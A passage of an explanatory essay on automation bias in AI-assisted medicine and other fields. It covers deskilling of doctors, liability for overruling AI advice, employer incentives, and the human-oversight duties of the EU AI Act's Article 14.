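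Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An eye-tracking study that both papers cite found that people's eyes move less across the image when AI marks growths for them. A doctor who alternates between working with and without AI might carry this habit into her unaided examinations, then lose it after she stops using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary for a reason like this, but no study has followed the same doctors through both situations.

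Hospitals would find it difficult to detect such a loss in an individual doctor. They would need about 820 of the doctor's unaided examinations from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Most of the Norwegian endoscopists did between 70 and 330 in each phase, so the results are weak evidence that the six of the 13 who appeared to get worse really did.

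### How lost skill weakens correction

A user who loses skill becomes worse at replacing the advice she rejects, even if she still recognises bad advice as well as before. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and she accepts 90 per cent of its right advice and 30 per cent of its wrong advice. In Lehner's model, if u is her accuracy after rejecting advice, then:

aided accuracy = .81 + .16u

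If u is 70 per cent, she is right 92.2 per cent of the time with the aid, which is more often than the aid alone. If her skill fades and u falls to 50 per cent, she is right 89 per cent of the time, which is less often than the aid alone. She will probably also become worse at recognising bad advice. If she then accepts half of the wrong advice, her accuracy falls further, to 88 per cent.

An organisation that measured only her aided accuracy would see a drop of about three or four points and might dismiss it. But her accuracy on the cases she has to solve herself has fallen by 20 points, which will matter when the system is out of order or meets a type of case it handles badly. People who step in only when a system fails need more training than before, because their ordinary work no longer gives them practice. An organisation can provide some practice by having staff do a share of cases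 without the aid, which would also show whether the group's unaided accuracy was falling.

### Who gets the blame?

A doctor who disagrees with the aid also has to consider what will happen if she overrules it and is wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9 per cent of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed it too.

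Doctors have a reason to agree with the aid whether or not it reports a problem. If a doctor follows a flag, the worst result is usually an unnecessary test. If she accepts a wrong "all clear", she has some protection in court because the aid made the same mistake. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, is concerned that doctors will order more scans to protect themselves, which would raise costs and worry patients.

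A jury also sees an unrepresentative sample of disagreements between doctors and AI. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, of which 30 show cancer, and a radiologist dismisses 900 of the flags, including three of the cancers. She was right about 897 of the 900, but only the other three could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong gives them some of this context, and in the simulations it made them less likely to rule against the doctor.

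Mock trials are an imperfect guide to real ones, and courts have set few precedents, but other research points to a similar imbalance. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the hospitals that adopt it or the regulators. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. That protection would make it legally safer for doctors to follow bad advice, so it would not by itself encourage them to question the aid. The laws would be more likely to do so if they also protected doctors who overruled the aid for a good, recorded reason.

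Employers also create incentives. Penda held clinicians accountable for red alerts they left unresolved, and they responded to more of them. That is useful when more than nine in ten alerts are sound. But obeying a harmful alert also improves a clinician's record, so the measure would become dangerous if the alerts got worse. Penda could instead have experts judge whether each response in a sample was justified, as experts did in the trial. Just telling people that they are responsible may achieve less. It did not make participants check more in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability for medical AI but rarely test its effects.

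### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. It mentions this tendency particularly for systems that inform or advise human decision-makers.

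These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. They will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Organisations that use AI must already support their staff's understanding of it.

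The main objection to Article 14 is that a duty to oversee a system does not give anyone the ability to oversee it. A radiologist who knows about automation bias knows some of the advice she accepts is wrong, but not which. If she has 30 seconds for each image, or her own skill has declined, knowing about the bias will not help her find the error.

Supporters can reply that the Act requires more than awareness. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A nurse or loan officer could cite that duty when asking for more time. But an organisation knows little about a person's competence to oversee a system unless it measures how well she does so in practice, since she can be good at her job and still be poor at catching a particular program's errors.

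An organisation could measure how many of the system's errors its staff catch by testing staff and system together, with extra errors added. With 50 added errors, it could estimate the share caught to within about 14 percentage points. If staff catch few of them, the organisation has to give them more time or training, change how it presents the advice, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard. The EU postponed the duties partly to allow time for technical standards that explain how suppliers can comply, and those standards could include such a test. Strong and colleagues note that one of the US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning already concerns the performance of the person and the AI together.
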